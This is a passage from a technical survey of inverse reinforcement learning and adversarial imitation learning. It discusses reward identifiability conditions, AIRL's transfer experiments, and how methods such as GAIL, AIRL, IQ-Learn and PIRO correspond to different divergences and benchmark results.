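Cao and colleagues wrote that Fu and colleagues do not state the role of actions precisely, and that on some readings the condition is not enough. Their counterexample is an environment with a single action that can lead anywhere. They also found the exact condition, which Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) put in an easily checked form in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let $T_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$. The differences $T_1 - T_a$, one for every other action $a$, are stacked vertically into a single matrix. With $n$ states, this matrix must have rank $n-1$. If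 some state-only reward fits the expert, this condition holds exactly when the demonstrations determine that reward up to a constant. In the three-state example, every row of the stacked matrix is (1/4, −1/2, 1/4), so the rank is 1 instead of 2. A third action that always leads to state 1 would raise it to 2.

Cao and colleagues also showed that the linking condition is necessary and sufficient when outcomes are certain. This also holds for random outcomes if each state has as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as it has possible next states.

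AIRL also has difficulty when transitions are random. At the optimum, $f$ should equal the log probability of the expert's action, which does not depend on the next state $s'$, but $f$ includes the term $h(s')$, which does. Fu and colleagues describe $f$ in this case as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. This is a reasonable approximation, but their recovery proof does not cover it.

### A random world, a maze and a disabled ant

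The first experiment used small random environments with 16 states, 4 actions and a reward of 1 for acting in one particular state. With a state-only reward, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped advantage instead. Fu and colleagues then drew new transition probabilities. The state-only reward still led to the best possible policy, while the state-action reward did only slightly better than acting at random. The state-only result is consistent with the exact rank condition. The three differences between actions in each of the 16 states give 48 equations for 15 unknown differences in potential, and with random transitions these equations are almost always enough to determine the unknowns.

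In the second experiment, an agent moved a point through a small maze to a goal. During training it had to go left around a wall, and in the test it had to go right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The state-action rewards encouraged the agent to follow its old path, which the wall now blocked.

The third experiment changed the agent's body. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, then Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs for the test. With AIRL's state-only reward, the ant learned to turn forwards and crawl on its hind legs. With the other imitation methods, it did not move forwards at all. The table gives average true returns over five runs.

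| Method | Disabled ant |
|---|---|
| TRPO on the true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Trajectory-level discriminator, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Trajectory-level discriminator, state-action reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL's policy, without retraining | −58.8 |

The difference between crawling and not moving is convincing, but the policy trained on the learned reward earned only 41 per cent of the return of one trained on the true reward with the same optimiser, so Fu and colleagues' phrase "optimal or near-optimal" does not fit the ant. GAIL had no reward to retrain on, so the comparison with it mainly shows that a policy for four working legs is useless with two. The trajectory-level method had already learned poorly in the original environment, so its failure is weak evidence about transfer.

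Some of AIRL's success may come from the simplicity of its reward, and not only from restricting that reward to states. According to the appendix, $g$ was a linear function in the continuous tasks, while $h$ and the rival discriminators were two-layer neural networks. A linear reward can absorb far less shaping than a network can.

### Optimisers and the rank of the transition matrix

Several later studies found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the optimiser. Many of those studies had replaced TRPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data and adds its own entropy bonus. Zhang and colleagues instead learned the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy method similar to TRPO, and used SAC only to train the new policy in the changed environment.

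They tested five transfers, three between mazes with different walls and two from the normal ant to one with disabled legs or with legs twice as long. In all five, their combination came close to an agent trained on the true reward, while rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. Rewards saved at several points late in training also worked consistently well. Each method had five runs and the pattern held across quite different tasks, which is good evidence that the choice of optimiser matters.

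Their explanation is less convincing. They prove that a reward learned with SAC retains a term that depends on the policy, and hence on the old dynamics. But in the proof, the learner has an entropy bonus and the expert doesn't. Under AIRL's assumptions, both have the bonus and the extra term disappears. A simpler possibility is that the entropy bonus is counted twice, since AIRL trains its policy on $f-\log\pi$, which already contains one, and SAC adds another.

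Zhang and colleagues also proposed replacing the linking condition with the requirement that $P-I$ have rank $n-1$, where $P$ is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the expert's policy and $I$ is the identity matrix. This condition does not guarantee that the reward can be recovered. In the two-state world where actions have no effect, every entry of $P$ is one half, so $P-I$ has rank 1, as required, but the demonstrations provide no information about the reward. The proof fails because it averages over the expert's actions, which discards the differences between actions that are the only evidence about the reward.

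The condition is not necessary either. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the agent can never leave state 1 or state 3, and moves from state 2 to each of the three states with probability 1/3. The rank of $P-I$ is 1, and they conclude that AIRL cannot recover the reward. But if state 2 has three actions, each of which always leads to a different state, then Cao and colleagues' condition holds, and the expert's choices determine the reward up to a constant.

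Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) defend the same condition in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* using random matrix theory, which studies the typical behaviour of large matrices with random entries. They draw each row of $P$ at random from all possible distributions. One singular value of $P-I$ is zero and the others approach 1 as the number of states $n$ grows, so the rank is $n-1$ with high probability. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states matched this result.

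They conclude that AIRL's framework does not cause the poor transfer. The mathematics does not support this, because $P-I$ can have the right rank even when the reward cannot be determined. Random rows are also a poor model of a maze, where each step leads only to a neighbouring cell. The proof extends to obstacles, but only around relatively few states, and in the simulations wider barriers moved some singular values further from 1.

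The paper also changes the explanation for SAC's failure, attributing it to the variance of the importance weights that correct for using old data, although SAC does not normally use such weights. The experiments with PPO and SAC are more useful than either explanation.

### Rewards that depend on actions

So far the true reward has depended only on the state, but effort, fuel and wear depend on what the agent does. Suppose the corridor's expert doesn't care about the charger but finds the left button stiff, so that its true reward is 0.9 for pressing "right". It again presses "right" 71 per cent of the time. A state-only method fits this behaviour with a reward of 1 in the charger's room. After the swap, an agent trained on that reward presses "left" to reach the charger, while the expert would keep pressing "right". Restricting the reward to states therefore assumes that the expert cares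 only about states, and no demonstration in the corridor could disprove that assumption.

In richer environments, the data can contradict the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. If two buttons both lead to the charger and the expert nearly always uses one of them, no state-only reward can explain the preference. The general test, from Cao and colleagues, is whether a single function of the state can account for all the log ratios between action probabilities. There are usually far more ratios than states, so a state-only reward often won't fit exactly. In that case, Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution to make the reward depend on actions as little as possible.

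The description of the state could also include the last action, so that a reward for effort becomes a reward for a state. But the corridor's demonstrations would then show the charger's room only with "right" as the last action, so they still would not reveal whether the expert liked the room or pressing "right".

### Evidence from several environments

Watching the expert in another environment separates the two explanations more reliably. After the swap, an expert who wants the charger presses "left", and one who dislikes the stiff button presses "right". Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that may choose any environment in which to watch the expert. It can find a reward over $d$ states to within an error of $\varepsilon$, and the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of $d/\varepsilon$.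 For a learner that can choose from only some environments, they proposed a greedy algorithm that picks environments to rule out as many remaining rewards as possible.

Cao and colleagues showed that two environments can be enough, even if the reward depends on actions. Each environment gives an expression for the same reward in terms of the expert's policy there and an unknown value function. Setting the two expressions equal gives $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknown values. If the only freedom left is to add constants, the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues turned this into another rank condition,

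$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1}&I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k}&I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1,$$

where the superscripts and subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the two environments.

The two environments may also share dynamics and differ only in the expert's discount factor. With γ = 0.5, a corridor expert who wants the charger presses "right" only 62 per cent of the time, because the reward comes a step later, while one who dislikes the left button still presses "right" 71 per cent of the time. Rolland and colleagues found that two discount factors suffice exactly when the action differences have rank $n-1$, the same condition under which a single expert determines a state-only reward. But the learner has to know both discount factors, and Skalse and Abate's results show that a small error in one of them can lead to a large error in the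 inferred reward.

A known deadline can serve the same purpose. On the last step, an expert who wants the charger has no reason to prefer either button, because the trip will be over before the reward arrives, while an expert who dislikes the left button still avoids it. Cao and colleagues extended earlier work on deterministic environments, giving conditions under which behaviour before a deadline determines a reward that doesn't change over time.

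None of these three comparisons determines the corridor robot's reward for the middle relative to the rooms, because in all of them the robot still alternates between the middle and the rooms. Adding a third environment, in which "left" leaves the robot in the middle, to the original and swapped ones would determine it.

Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of environments is enough to fully identify the reward if part of the state, such as the weather or a stock market, evolves independently of everything else. For example, an expert who can't influence the weather behaves the same whether they love or hate rain for its own sake. This ambiguity does no harm in a new environment where the agent still can't influence the weather, so a learned reward can transfer without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which a reward that fits two experts leads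 to an optimal policy in a third environment, even though the reward remains ambiguous.

A tiny difference between environments can also satisfy a rank condition as well as a large one. In practice, a learner estimates the action probabilities, and often the dynamics, from data. If the two environments are almost the same, small errors in these estimates become large errors in the reward. Cao and colleagues therefore stress that the equations should be well conditioned, so that small errors in the inputs cause only small errors in the solution.

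Villin and colleagues use this idea to choose where to collect demonstrations. For each environment, they measure how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to a small change in the reward weights. Shaping produces no response. A change that produces a strong response can be detected from few demonstrations. The learner first requests demonstrations from each environment in turn, until its estimate is good enough to guide the choice. It then always picks the environment from which it expects to learn most about the weights that are still uncertain. This is useful when changing the environment is much easier than obtaining a demonstration, as in a laboratory that can easily change an object's mass or friction but needs a skilled operator for every recording.

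They proved that after $n$ rounds of demonstrations, the worst loss across the available environments falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$, however many environments there are. The same rate holds for an environment outside the set, except that a fixed error may remain. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward, and its rewards worked best under dynamics that none of the demonstrations had covered. The theory requires a long first phase, whose length grows with the fourth power of the trajectory length, but a much shorter one worked well in practice.

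## How the objectives differ

All six methods look for a reward that separates the expert from the learner and a policy that closes the gap. Most of them fit a single formula,

$$\min_\pi\max_r\;\mathbb{E}_E[r]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\psi(r)-\lambda H(\pi).$$

The first two terms are the expert's expected reward minus the policy's, under the reward $r$. ψ is a penalty on the reward, and λ weights the entropy bonus. Maximising over $r$ turns the first three terms into the conjugate $\psi^*(\rho_E-\rho_\pi)$. When ψ is convex, the duality theorem behind GAIL allows the minimum and maximum to be swapped, so the choice of allowed rewards and penalty also determines the distance used to compare the policy's behaviour with the expert's.

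| Method | Rewards allowed | Penalty ψ | Distance | Needs known dynamics | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | Weighted sums of features | None | Infinite unless feature counts match | Yes | Weights, path probabilities |
| Maximum causal entropy | Weighted sums of features | None | Infinite unless feature counts match | Yes | Weights, policy |
| Gaussian process, fixed kernel | Functions of the features | $\frac{1}{2N}r^\top K^{-1}r$ | Squared kernel distance, times $N/2$ | Yes | Reward function |
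| Guided cost learning | Neural networks | On uneven or falling rewards along a trajectory | No familiar name | No | Policy, local reward |
| GAIL | Any positive function | $\mathbb{E}_E[r-\log(1-e^{-r})]$ | Jensen–Shannon | No | Policy |
| AIRL | Any function, or a state reward plus shaping | $\mathbb{E}_E[r+e^{-r-1}]$ | Reverse KL | No | Policy, reward |

The 2008 maximum-entropy method fits the formula only when each action has a certain outcome. When outcomes are random, the method minimizes over a set that also includes path distributions no policy can produce.

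AIRL's penalty comes from a general recipe. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, showed that a suitable penalty produces any f-divergence, a family of distances that average a convex function of the ratio of two densities. With AIRL's penalty, the maximum is at

$$r=\log\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi}-1,$$

and the distance is KL($\rho_\pi$‖$\rho_E$). Apart from the constant, this $r$ is the signal on which AIRL trains its policy, $f-\log\pi$. It becomes the same everywhere once the policies match, just as GAIL's reward does. The reward that AIRL returns is $f$, the signal with $\log\pi$ added back. The entropy bonus is already part of the signal, so λ is zero in this row.

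### The Gaussian-process distance

Levine and colleagues maximise the log-likelihood of the demonstrations plus the log of the prior. Suppose first that the kernel is fixed and every state is an inducing point. The prior then contributes $-\frac12r^\top K^{-1}r$ and a constant. The log-likelihood of $N$ demonstrations is $N$ times the average for one, so dividing everything by $N$ gives the penalty

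$$\psi(r)=\frac{1}{2N}r^\top K^{-1}r.$$

To find its conjugate, write $x$ for the difference between the expert's and the policy's visits to each state, and maximise $x^\top r-\psi(r)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $x=K^{-1}r/N$, so

$$r=NKx,\qquad \psi^*(x)=\frac N2\,x^\top Kx=\frac N2\sum_{s,s'}x(s)\,k(s,s')\,x(s').$$

The square root of $x^\top Kx$ is a kernel distance called the maximum mean discrepancy. Under the formula for $r$, a state earns a high reward if the expert visits states like it more often than the policy does. Expert and policy visits to similar states partly cancel. If the expert always stops at one petrol station and the policy always stops at another with nearly the same features, the kernel distance is small, whereas the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum.

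The factor $N$ controls how closely the policy must match the expert. With few demonstrations, the entropy bonus keeps the policy more random than the data, but with many, the distance term outweighs the bonus.

With fewer inducing points than states, the same steps give the same formula with $K$ replaced by $K_{ru}K^{-1}K_{ur}$, where the $K$ inside the product covers only the inducing points. Differences between behaviours that this product cannot represent no longer affect the formula's value.

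This derivation joins the prior of Levine and colleagues to the conjugate formula of *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*; neither paper contains it. It also needs some care with the likelihood. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the likelihood with the saddle-point objective, one trajectory at a time. Without discounting,

$$-\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)=V(s_0)-\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\sum_t\Big(V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big).$$

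The last sum measures the expert's luck, and is positive if the expert kept landing in better states than expected under the dynamics. It is zero when outcomes are certain, and averages to zero over unlimited data. In a finite sample with random outcomes, the sum remains, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that it makes the likelihood non-convex in general, while the saddle-point objective stays convex. The kernel distance is therefore exact on a road map but only approximate on objectworld, where 30 per cent of moves did not go as intended.

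The derivation fails once the kernel is learned. Take the simplest case, in which the rewards of $n$ states are uncorrelated and share a variance β. The negative log prior is

$$\frac{\|r\|^2}{2\beta}+\frac n2\log\beta,$$

up to a constant. The best β for a given reward is $\|r\|^2/n$, and substituting it leaves $n\log\|r\|$ plus a constant. Doubling the length of the reward vector from 1 to 2 adds $0.69n$ to this penalty, while going from 2 to 3 adds only $0.41n$. A convex penalty could not level off like that. It also falls without limit as the reward approaches zero, so the conjugate is infinite for every $x$ and there is no distance left to minimise. The extra prior on the kernel parameters stops the collapse, but Levine and colleagues still describe the full problem as generally non-convex.

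The closest parallel in Ho and Ermon's paper is feature matching, which minimises the distance between feature counts. A Gaussian process with the linear kernel $\phi(s)\cdot\phi(s')$ gives $N/2$ times the square of that distance, so other kernels extend feature matching to much longer, even infinite, lists of features. Kernel distances have also appeared explicitly in imitation learning. *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching* (2020) cites a paper titled *Imitation learning via kernel mean embedding*. A kernel mean embedding is the average of a kernel's features over a distribution, and the kernel distance is the distance between two such averages.

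### One choice between two roads

The toll example illustrates the differences with one state and two actions. The drivers take the toll road 80 per cent of the time.

Maximum entropy must match the frequencies exactly, so the reward gap between the roads is ln 4, or 1.386. Maximum causal entropy gives the same answer because nothing is random after the choice. Guided cost learning also gives this answer if it has enough samples to estimate the partition function.

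For the Gaussian process, suppose each road's reward has variance 1, the two are uncorrelated, and there are ten demonstrations, eight of them on the toll road. If the policy takes the toll road with probability $p$, the formula $r=NKx$ gives rewards of $10(0.8-p)$ and $-10(0.8-p)$. The gap $g$ must therefore satisfy

$$g=20\Big(0.8-\frac{e^g}{1+e^g}\Big),$$

which gives $g$ = 1.08 and a policy that takes the toll road 75 per cent of the time. With a hundred demonstrations in the same proportion, the gap rises to 1.34. If instead the kernel gives the two roads a correlation of 0.9, ten demonstrations produce a gap of only 0.40 and a 60/40 policy, because the prior says that such similar roads should have similar rewards.

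GAIL and AIRL have the same best discriminator outputs in this example. Against a random learner, they are 0.615 for one road and 0.286 for the other, and once the learner matches the expert, they are 0.5 for both. AIRL's $f$, however, still differs between the two roads by as much as it did at the start.

| Method | Reward gap | Toll-road probability |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, causal entropy, guided cost learning | 1.386 | 80% |
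| Gaussian process, 10 demonstrations | 1.08 | 75% |
| GAIL, at the start | 0.62 | 50% |
| GAIL, after matching | 0 | 80% |
| AIRL, after matching | 1.386 | 80% |

The Gaussian process is the only method here whose final policy differs from the data. That is sensible with ten observations, since eight out of ten is weak evidence that the true rate is exactly 80 per cent. Without an added penalty, the other methods would learn the same policy from eight trips out of ten as from 8,000 out of 10,000.

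### Forward and reverse KL

In imitation, the forward KL divergence, KL($\rho_E$‖$\rho_\pi$), penalises the learner for leaving out things that the expert does. The reverse divergence, KL($\rho_\pi$‖$\rho_E$), penalises the learner for doing things that the expert rarely does. If the learner can copy the expert exactly, both reach zero at the same policy, but if it can't, they may favour different policies.

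For example, suppose an expert passes a tree on the left or the right with equal probability, about one metre from its centre, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The learner can represent only a single bell curve. The curve that minimises the forward KL is centred on the tree and has a standard deviation of 1.02 metres. A learner using it would pass within half a metre of the tree's centre 38 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for the expert. A learner using a narrow curve on the right-hand side would never take the left-hand route but would almost always miss the tree.

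| Learner's curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Wide, centred on the tree | 0.94 | 3.7 |
| Narrow, on the right | 24.3 | 0.69 |

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) reports that behavioural cloning and GAIL often blend separate modes of behaviour in this way, and that an approximation to the reverse KL imitates such experts more reliably. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) also focuses on the reverse KL because the forward KL can produce dangerous behaviour. But a policy that always passes on the right predicts the expert's next action poorly, so there is reason to prefer the forward KL when the goal is prediction, as in the taxi study.

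Ghasemipour and colleagues classify behavioural cloning as minimising the forward KL between action probabilities, averaged over the states that the expert visits, AIRL as minimising the reverse KL between occupancy measures, and GAIL as minimising their Jensen–Shannon divergence, minus any entropy bonus. They also assign the forward KL to DAgger, averaged over the states in its growing dataset, whereas Ke and colleagues associate DAgger with total variation, another measure of distance. DAgger can use various supervised losses, so its divergence depends on which loss one assumes.

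Maximum entropy methods involve both directions of the KL divergence. Fitting the reward by maximum likelihood minimises the forward divergence, KL($p_E$‖$p_\theta$), where $p_E$ is the expert's trajectory distribution and $p_\theta$ is the one the reward defines. Training the policy on reward plus entropy minimises the reverse divergence, KL($p_\pi$‖$p_\theta$), where $p_\pi$ is the policy's trajectory distribution. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive both results in *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

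Whether training minimises the forward or the reverse KL depends on whether the policy or the discriminator is fully optimised between updates to the other. If the policy becomes optimal after every change in the reward, then $p_\pi$ equals $p_\theta$ in deterministic environments, and the learner minimises the forward KL from the expert to the policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the same for stochastic environments with the causal-entropy policy. If the discriminator becomes optimal after every change in the policy, as Ghasemipour and colleagues assume for AIRL, the policy updates descend the reverse KL. Real implementations take small steps on both the policy and the discriminator, so the claim that AIRL minimises the reverse KL describes an idealised version of the algorithm.

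### Is it the direction or the states?

Adversarial methods use a different divergence from cloning, and they match the states the expert visits as well as its actions. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried to find out which difference explains the adversarial methods' better results. They built a forward-KL version of AIRL, called FAIRL, by changing the policy's reward. With $u=\rho_E/\rho_\pi$, AIRL's reward is $\log u$ and FAIRL's is $-u\log u$, whose average under the policy is minus the forward KL.

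They tested the methods on four simulated running and walking tasks, using 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations and keeping only every twentieth step of each. The table gives the average return over three runs with 32 demonstrations, when the policy takes its most probable action at each step.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 872 | 147 | 726 | 2,253 |
| AIRL | 8,347 | 5,984 | 4,433 | 3,425 |
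| FAIRL | 8,302 | 6,365 | 4,807 | 3,428 |
| DAgger | 8,418 | 6,978 | 4,874 | 3,460 |

FAIRL did as well as AIRL and far better than behavioral cloning. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude from this that the gain over cloning comes from matching the expert's states, not from the direction of the KL divergence.

The conclusion is probably right, but FAIRL is not the best evidence for it. In the toll example with a random learner, $u$ is 1.6 for the toll road and 0.4 for the free road, so FAIRL's rewards are −0.75 and 0.37. Their average is −0.19, which is minus the forward KL, as intended. But a reinforcement learning step treats the rewards as fixed and moves towards the larger one, so it sends the learner to the free road, away from what the drivers do. This gradient is wrong because it ignores how the rewards change with the policy. Using $u$ itself as the reward would give the right gradient.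 FAIRL worked in practice, presumably because real discriminators and optimisers are far from this ideal, but that leaves it unclear which divergence it was minimising.

DAgger provides cleaner evidence. Ghasemipour and colleagues classify it as using the same forward KL on actions as cloning and differing only in the states at which it compares them. It scored highest on all four tasks. The direction could still matter elsewhere, because these experts had no separate modes to blend. Ghasemipour and colleagues say that a proper test would need experts with separate modes.

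The same idea works without an expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues drew target distributions by hand, as lines and points in space, and trained a simulated arm to match them with the positions of its tip. The arm learned to push an object, though much less well than with a reward designed for the task. But matching states alone is not imitation, because different policies can visit the same states equally often.

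### Replacing the discriminator with a value function

A discriminator is one way to solve the saddle-point problem, and several methods avoid it. *IQ-Learn* (2021) searches over soft action values instead of rewards and policies. Any function $Q(s,a)$ fixes a soft value $V(s)=\log\sum_ae^{Q(s,a)}$, a policy $e^{Q-V}$ and, through the soft Bellman equation, a reward

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

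The policy is always optimal for that reward, so the inner reinforcement learning problem disappears. What remains is a single maximisation,

$$\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}_E[r_Q]-\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]-\psi(r_Q).$$

In the toll example, this again gives a gap of 1.386 when there is no penalty. The method adds fewer than 15 lines of code to a standard soft Q-learning or soft actor-critic program. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) used it because adversarial training was unstable, and recovered the reward from the learned values as $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$. This formula is exact when each action has only one possible outcome.

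Without the penalty ψ, the values cancel as they did for maximum causal entropy, and the objective is just the discounted log-likelihood of the expert's actions under the policy $e^{Q-V}$. If every $Q$ is allowed, this is behavioural cloning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove more generally that cloning with a given class of policies is equivalent to saddle-point IRL with the logs of those policies as the rewards. So removing the discriminator does not by itself give the learner any information beyond what a clone has. Any further information must come from a restriction or a penalty on $r_Q$, which depends on where actions lead.

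A common choice is a penalty on the square of the reward, averaged over a mixture of expert and learner data. Zhou and colleagues trace this to LS-IQ, a successor of IQ-Learn, and relate it to a bounded version of the chi-squared divergence. With equal shares of each kind of data and a weight of α/2 on the squared reward, the best reward is

$$r=\frac2\alpha\cdot\frac{\rho_E-\rho_\pi}{\rho_E+\rho_\pi},$$

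which can never exceed 2/α in size. With α = 1 and a random learner, the rewards are 0.46 for the toll road and −0.86 for the free road.

Zhou and colleagues point out that a squared penalty limits the size of the reward but does not necessarily make it smooth. Two nearly identical states can still receive very different rewards. The Gaussian-process penalty discourages this because its matrix $K^{-1}$ links states with similar features.

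### Likelihood, densities and goals

Maximum-likelihood IRL keeps an explicit reward and alternates one round of policy improvement with one gradient step on the reward. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, show that this method, IQ-Learn and several others all maximise the likelihood of the expert's behaviour, some with an added penalty. That likelihood and the saddle-point objective agree given unlimited data, so the "adversarial" and "non-adversarial" methods here differ more in how they search than in their goals.

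Chen and colleagues also propose PIRO, a method that limits how far the reward may move in each update. They prove that the likelihood never falls if each update maximises a lower bound, the predicted improvement minus $C$ times the largest change in any reward. But with two actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, their formula gives a $C$ of about 111,000, while changing every reward by at most one unit can produce a predicted improvement of at most $2/(1-\gamma)$, or 20. The bound is therefore always highest at the old reward, and a learner that followed the theory exactly would never change it. The practical algorithm replaces $C$ with an adjustable number, so the case for it rests on experiments.

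One can also pursue the reverse KL in two separate stages. *Imitation with Neural Density Models* (2020) starts from the identity

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\log\rho_E]+H(\rho_\pi).$$

The learner first estimates the density of the expert's state-action pairs, then uses the logarithm of that density as a fixed reward. For the toll road, this again gives a gap of 1.386. The entropy bonus covers the whole occupancy measure, so it rewards variety in states as well as actions. The hard part becomes estimating a density in many dimensions from a few demonstrations.

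Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, also avoid the adversarial game. They use least squares on the soft Bellman equation to select one reward from all those consistent with the expert's policy. The selected reward is unique by convention and may not be the one the expert had.

Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, shrink the set of rewards until inference becomes easy. They assume that the expert wants to reach one goal state $g$, so finding the reward means finding the goal. By Bayes' theorem,

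$$P(g\mid\tau)\propto P(g)\,\frac{e^{R_g(\tau)}}{Z_g},$$

where $R_g(\tau)$ is the trajectory's reward for goal $g$ and $Z_g$ the partition function. Dividing by $Z_g$ corrects for how easy a goal is to reach. Suppose that nine of ten routes pass the station, only one passes a certain cottage, and that one passes the station too. Reaching the goal is worth 1. A driver who takes the cottage route satisfies either goal, so ignoring $Z_g$ leaves a tie. But $Z_g$ is $9e+1$, or 25.5, for the station and $e+9$, or 11.7, for the cottage, so the cottage gets a probability of 68 per cent. Wantlin and colleagues prove that an earlier method which omits this correction systematically misreads the demonstrator.

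The agent trains without demonstrations or rewards. It sets itself goals in places it has seldom visited, practises reaching them, and learns to infer the goal from a trajectory. Given one demonstration, it infers the goal and heads for it with no further training. The method still uses a classifier, but this one distinguishes states that a trajectory later reaches from random ones, so it isn't trained against the policy. On a standard benchmark, the method outperformed earlier ones that also imitate from a single demonstration without further training. It is limited by its set of goals. If the toll road is a goal with a reward of 1, eight toll trips out of ten identify it with 99.8 per cent probability, but the resulting policy takes the toll road 73 per cent of the time, because the method doesn't infer the size of the reward.

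### Is adversarial training necessary?

*SR-Reward* (2025) notes that no theoretical guarantee shows that adversarial training beats inferring a reward first and learning a policy afterwards. Zhou and colleagues, who work on adversarial methods, concede that the success of behavioural cloning shows that imitation does not always require practice in the environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, for saddle-point IRL with a linear reward, the excess forward KL falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations. This result holds however the saddle-point problem is solved, even if no reward in the class explains the expert perfectly.

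The experiments conflict. Chen and colleagues gave each method a single expert trajectory on five simulated tasks and averaged five runs.

| Method | Ant | Humanoid | Walker | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1,632 | 418 | 384 | 1,034 | 221 |
| GAIL | 997 | 508 | 4,158 | 3,536 | 1,299 |
| AIRL | 991 | 281 | 73 | 14 | 2,251 |
| IQ-Learn | 3,590 | 1,848 | 3,023 | 3,425 | 3,826 |
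| Maximum-likelihood IRL | 5,383 | 5,573 | 4,795 | 3,316 | 11,873 |
| PIRO | 5,967 | 5,955 | 5,644 | 3,362 | 12,587 |
| Expert | 5,926 | 5,501 | 5,525 | 3,633 | 12,266 |

The two methods that learn an explicit reward by maximum likelihood came close to the expert on every task in this comparison, and GAIL led only on Hopper. PIRO was also ahead on three maze tasks and a pen-turning task with human demonstrations, though on the pen task it scored only 254 against the expert's 1,063. It was slower than GAIL, taking 96 to 178 seconds per iteration rather than 3 to 14.

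Chirra and colleagues found the opposite for IQ-Learn. On a normalised scale, adversarial imitation with their discovered reward formula scored 0.88 on Ant, 0.90 on HalfCheetah, 1.72 on Hopper and 0.97 on Walker. IQ-Learn, run with its creators' code, scored between −0.32 and 0.03 and did no better than cloning on any of the four tasks.

In both studies the researchers' own method won, and the losing methods did suspiciously badly. AIRL scored only 14 on Hopper and 73 on Walker, compared with 3,393 and 3,979 in Ghasemipour and colleagues' tests with four thinned demonstrations. The versions of the tasks and the data differ, but a gap that large suggests poor settings more than a flaw in the objective. IQ-Learn's failure on Ant is just as hard to reconcile with its score of 3,590 in Chen and colleagues' table. These comparisons show that methods without a discriminator can reach expert level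 from one trajectory, but not that adversarial methods can't. A fair ranking would require people with no stake in the result to tune each method with equal effort.
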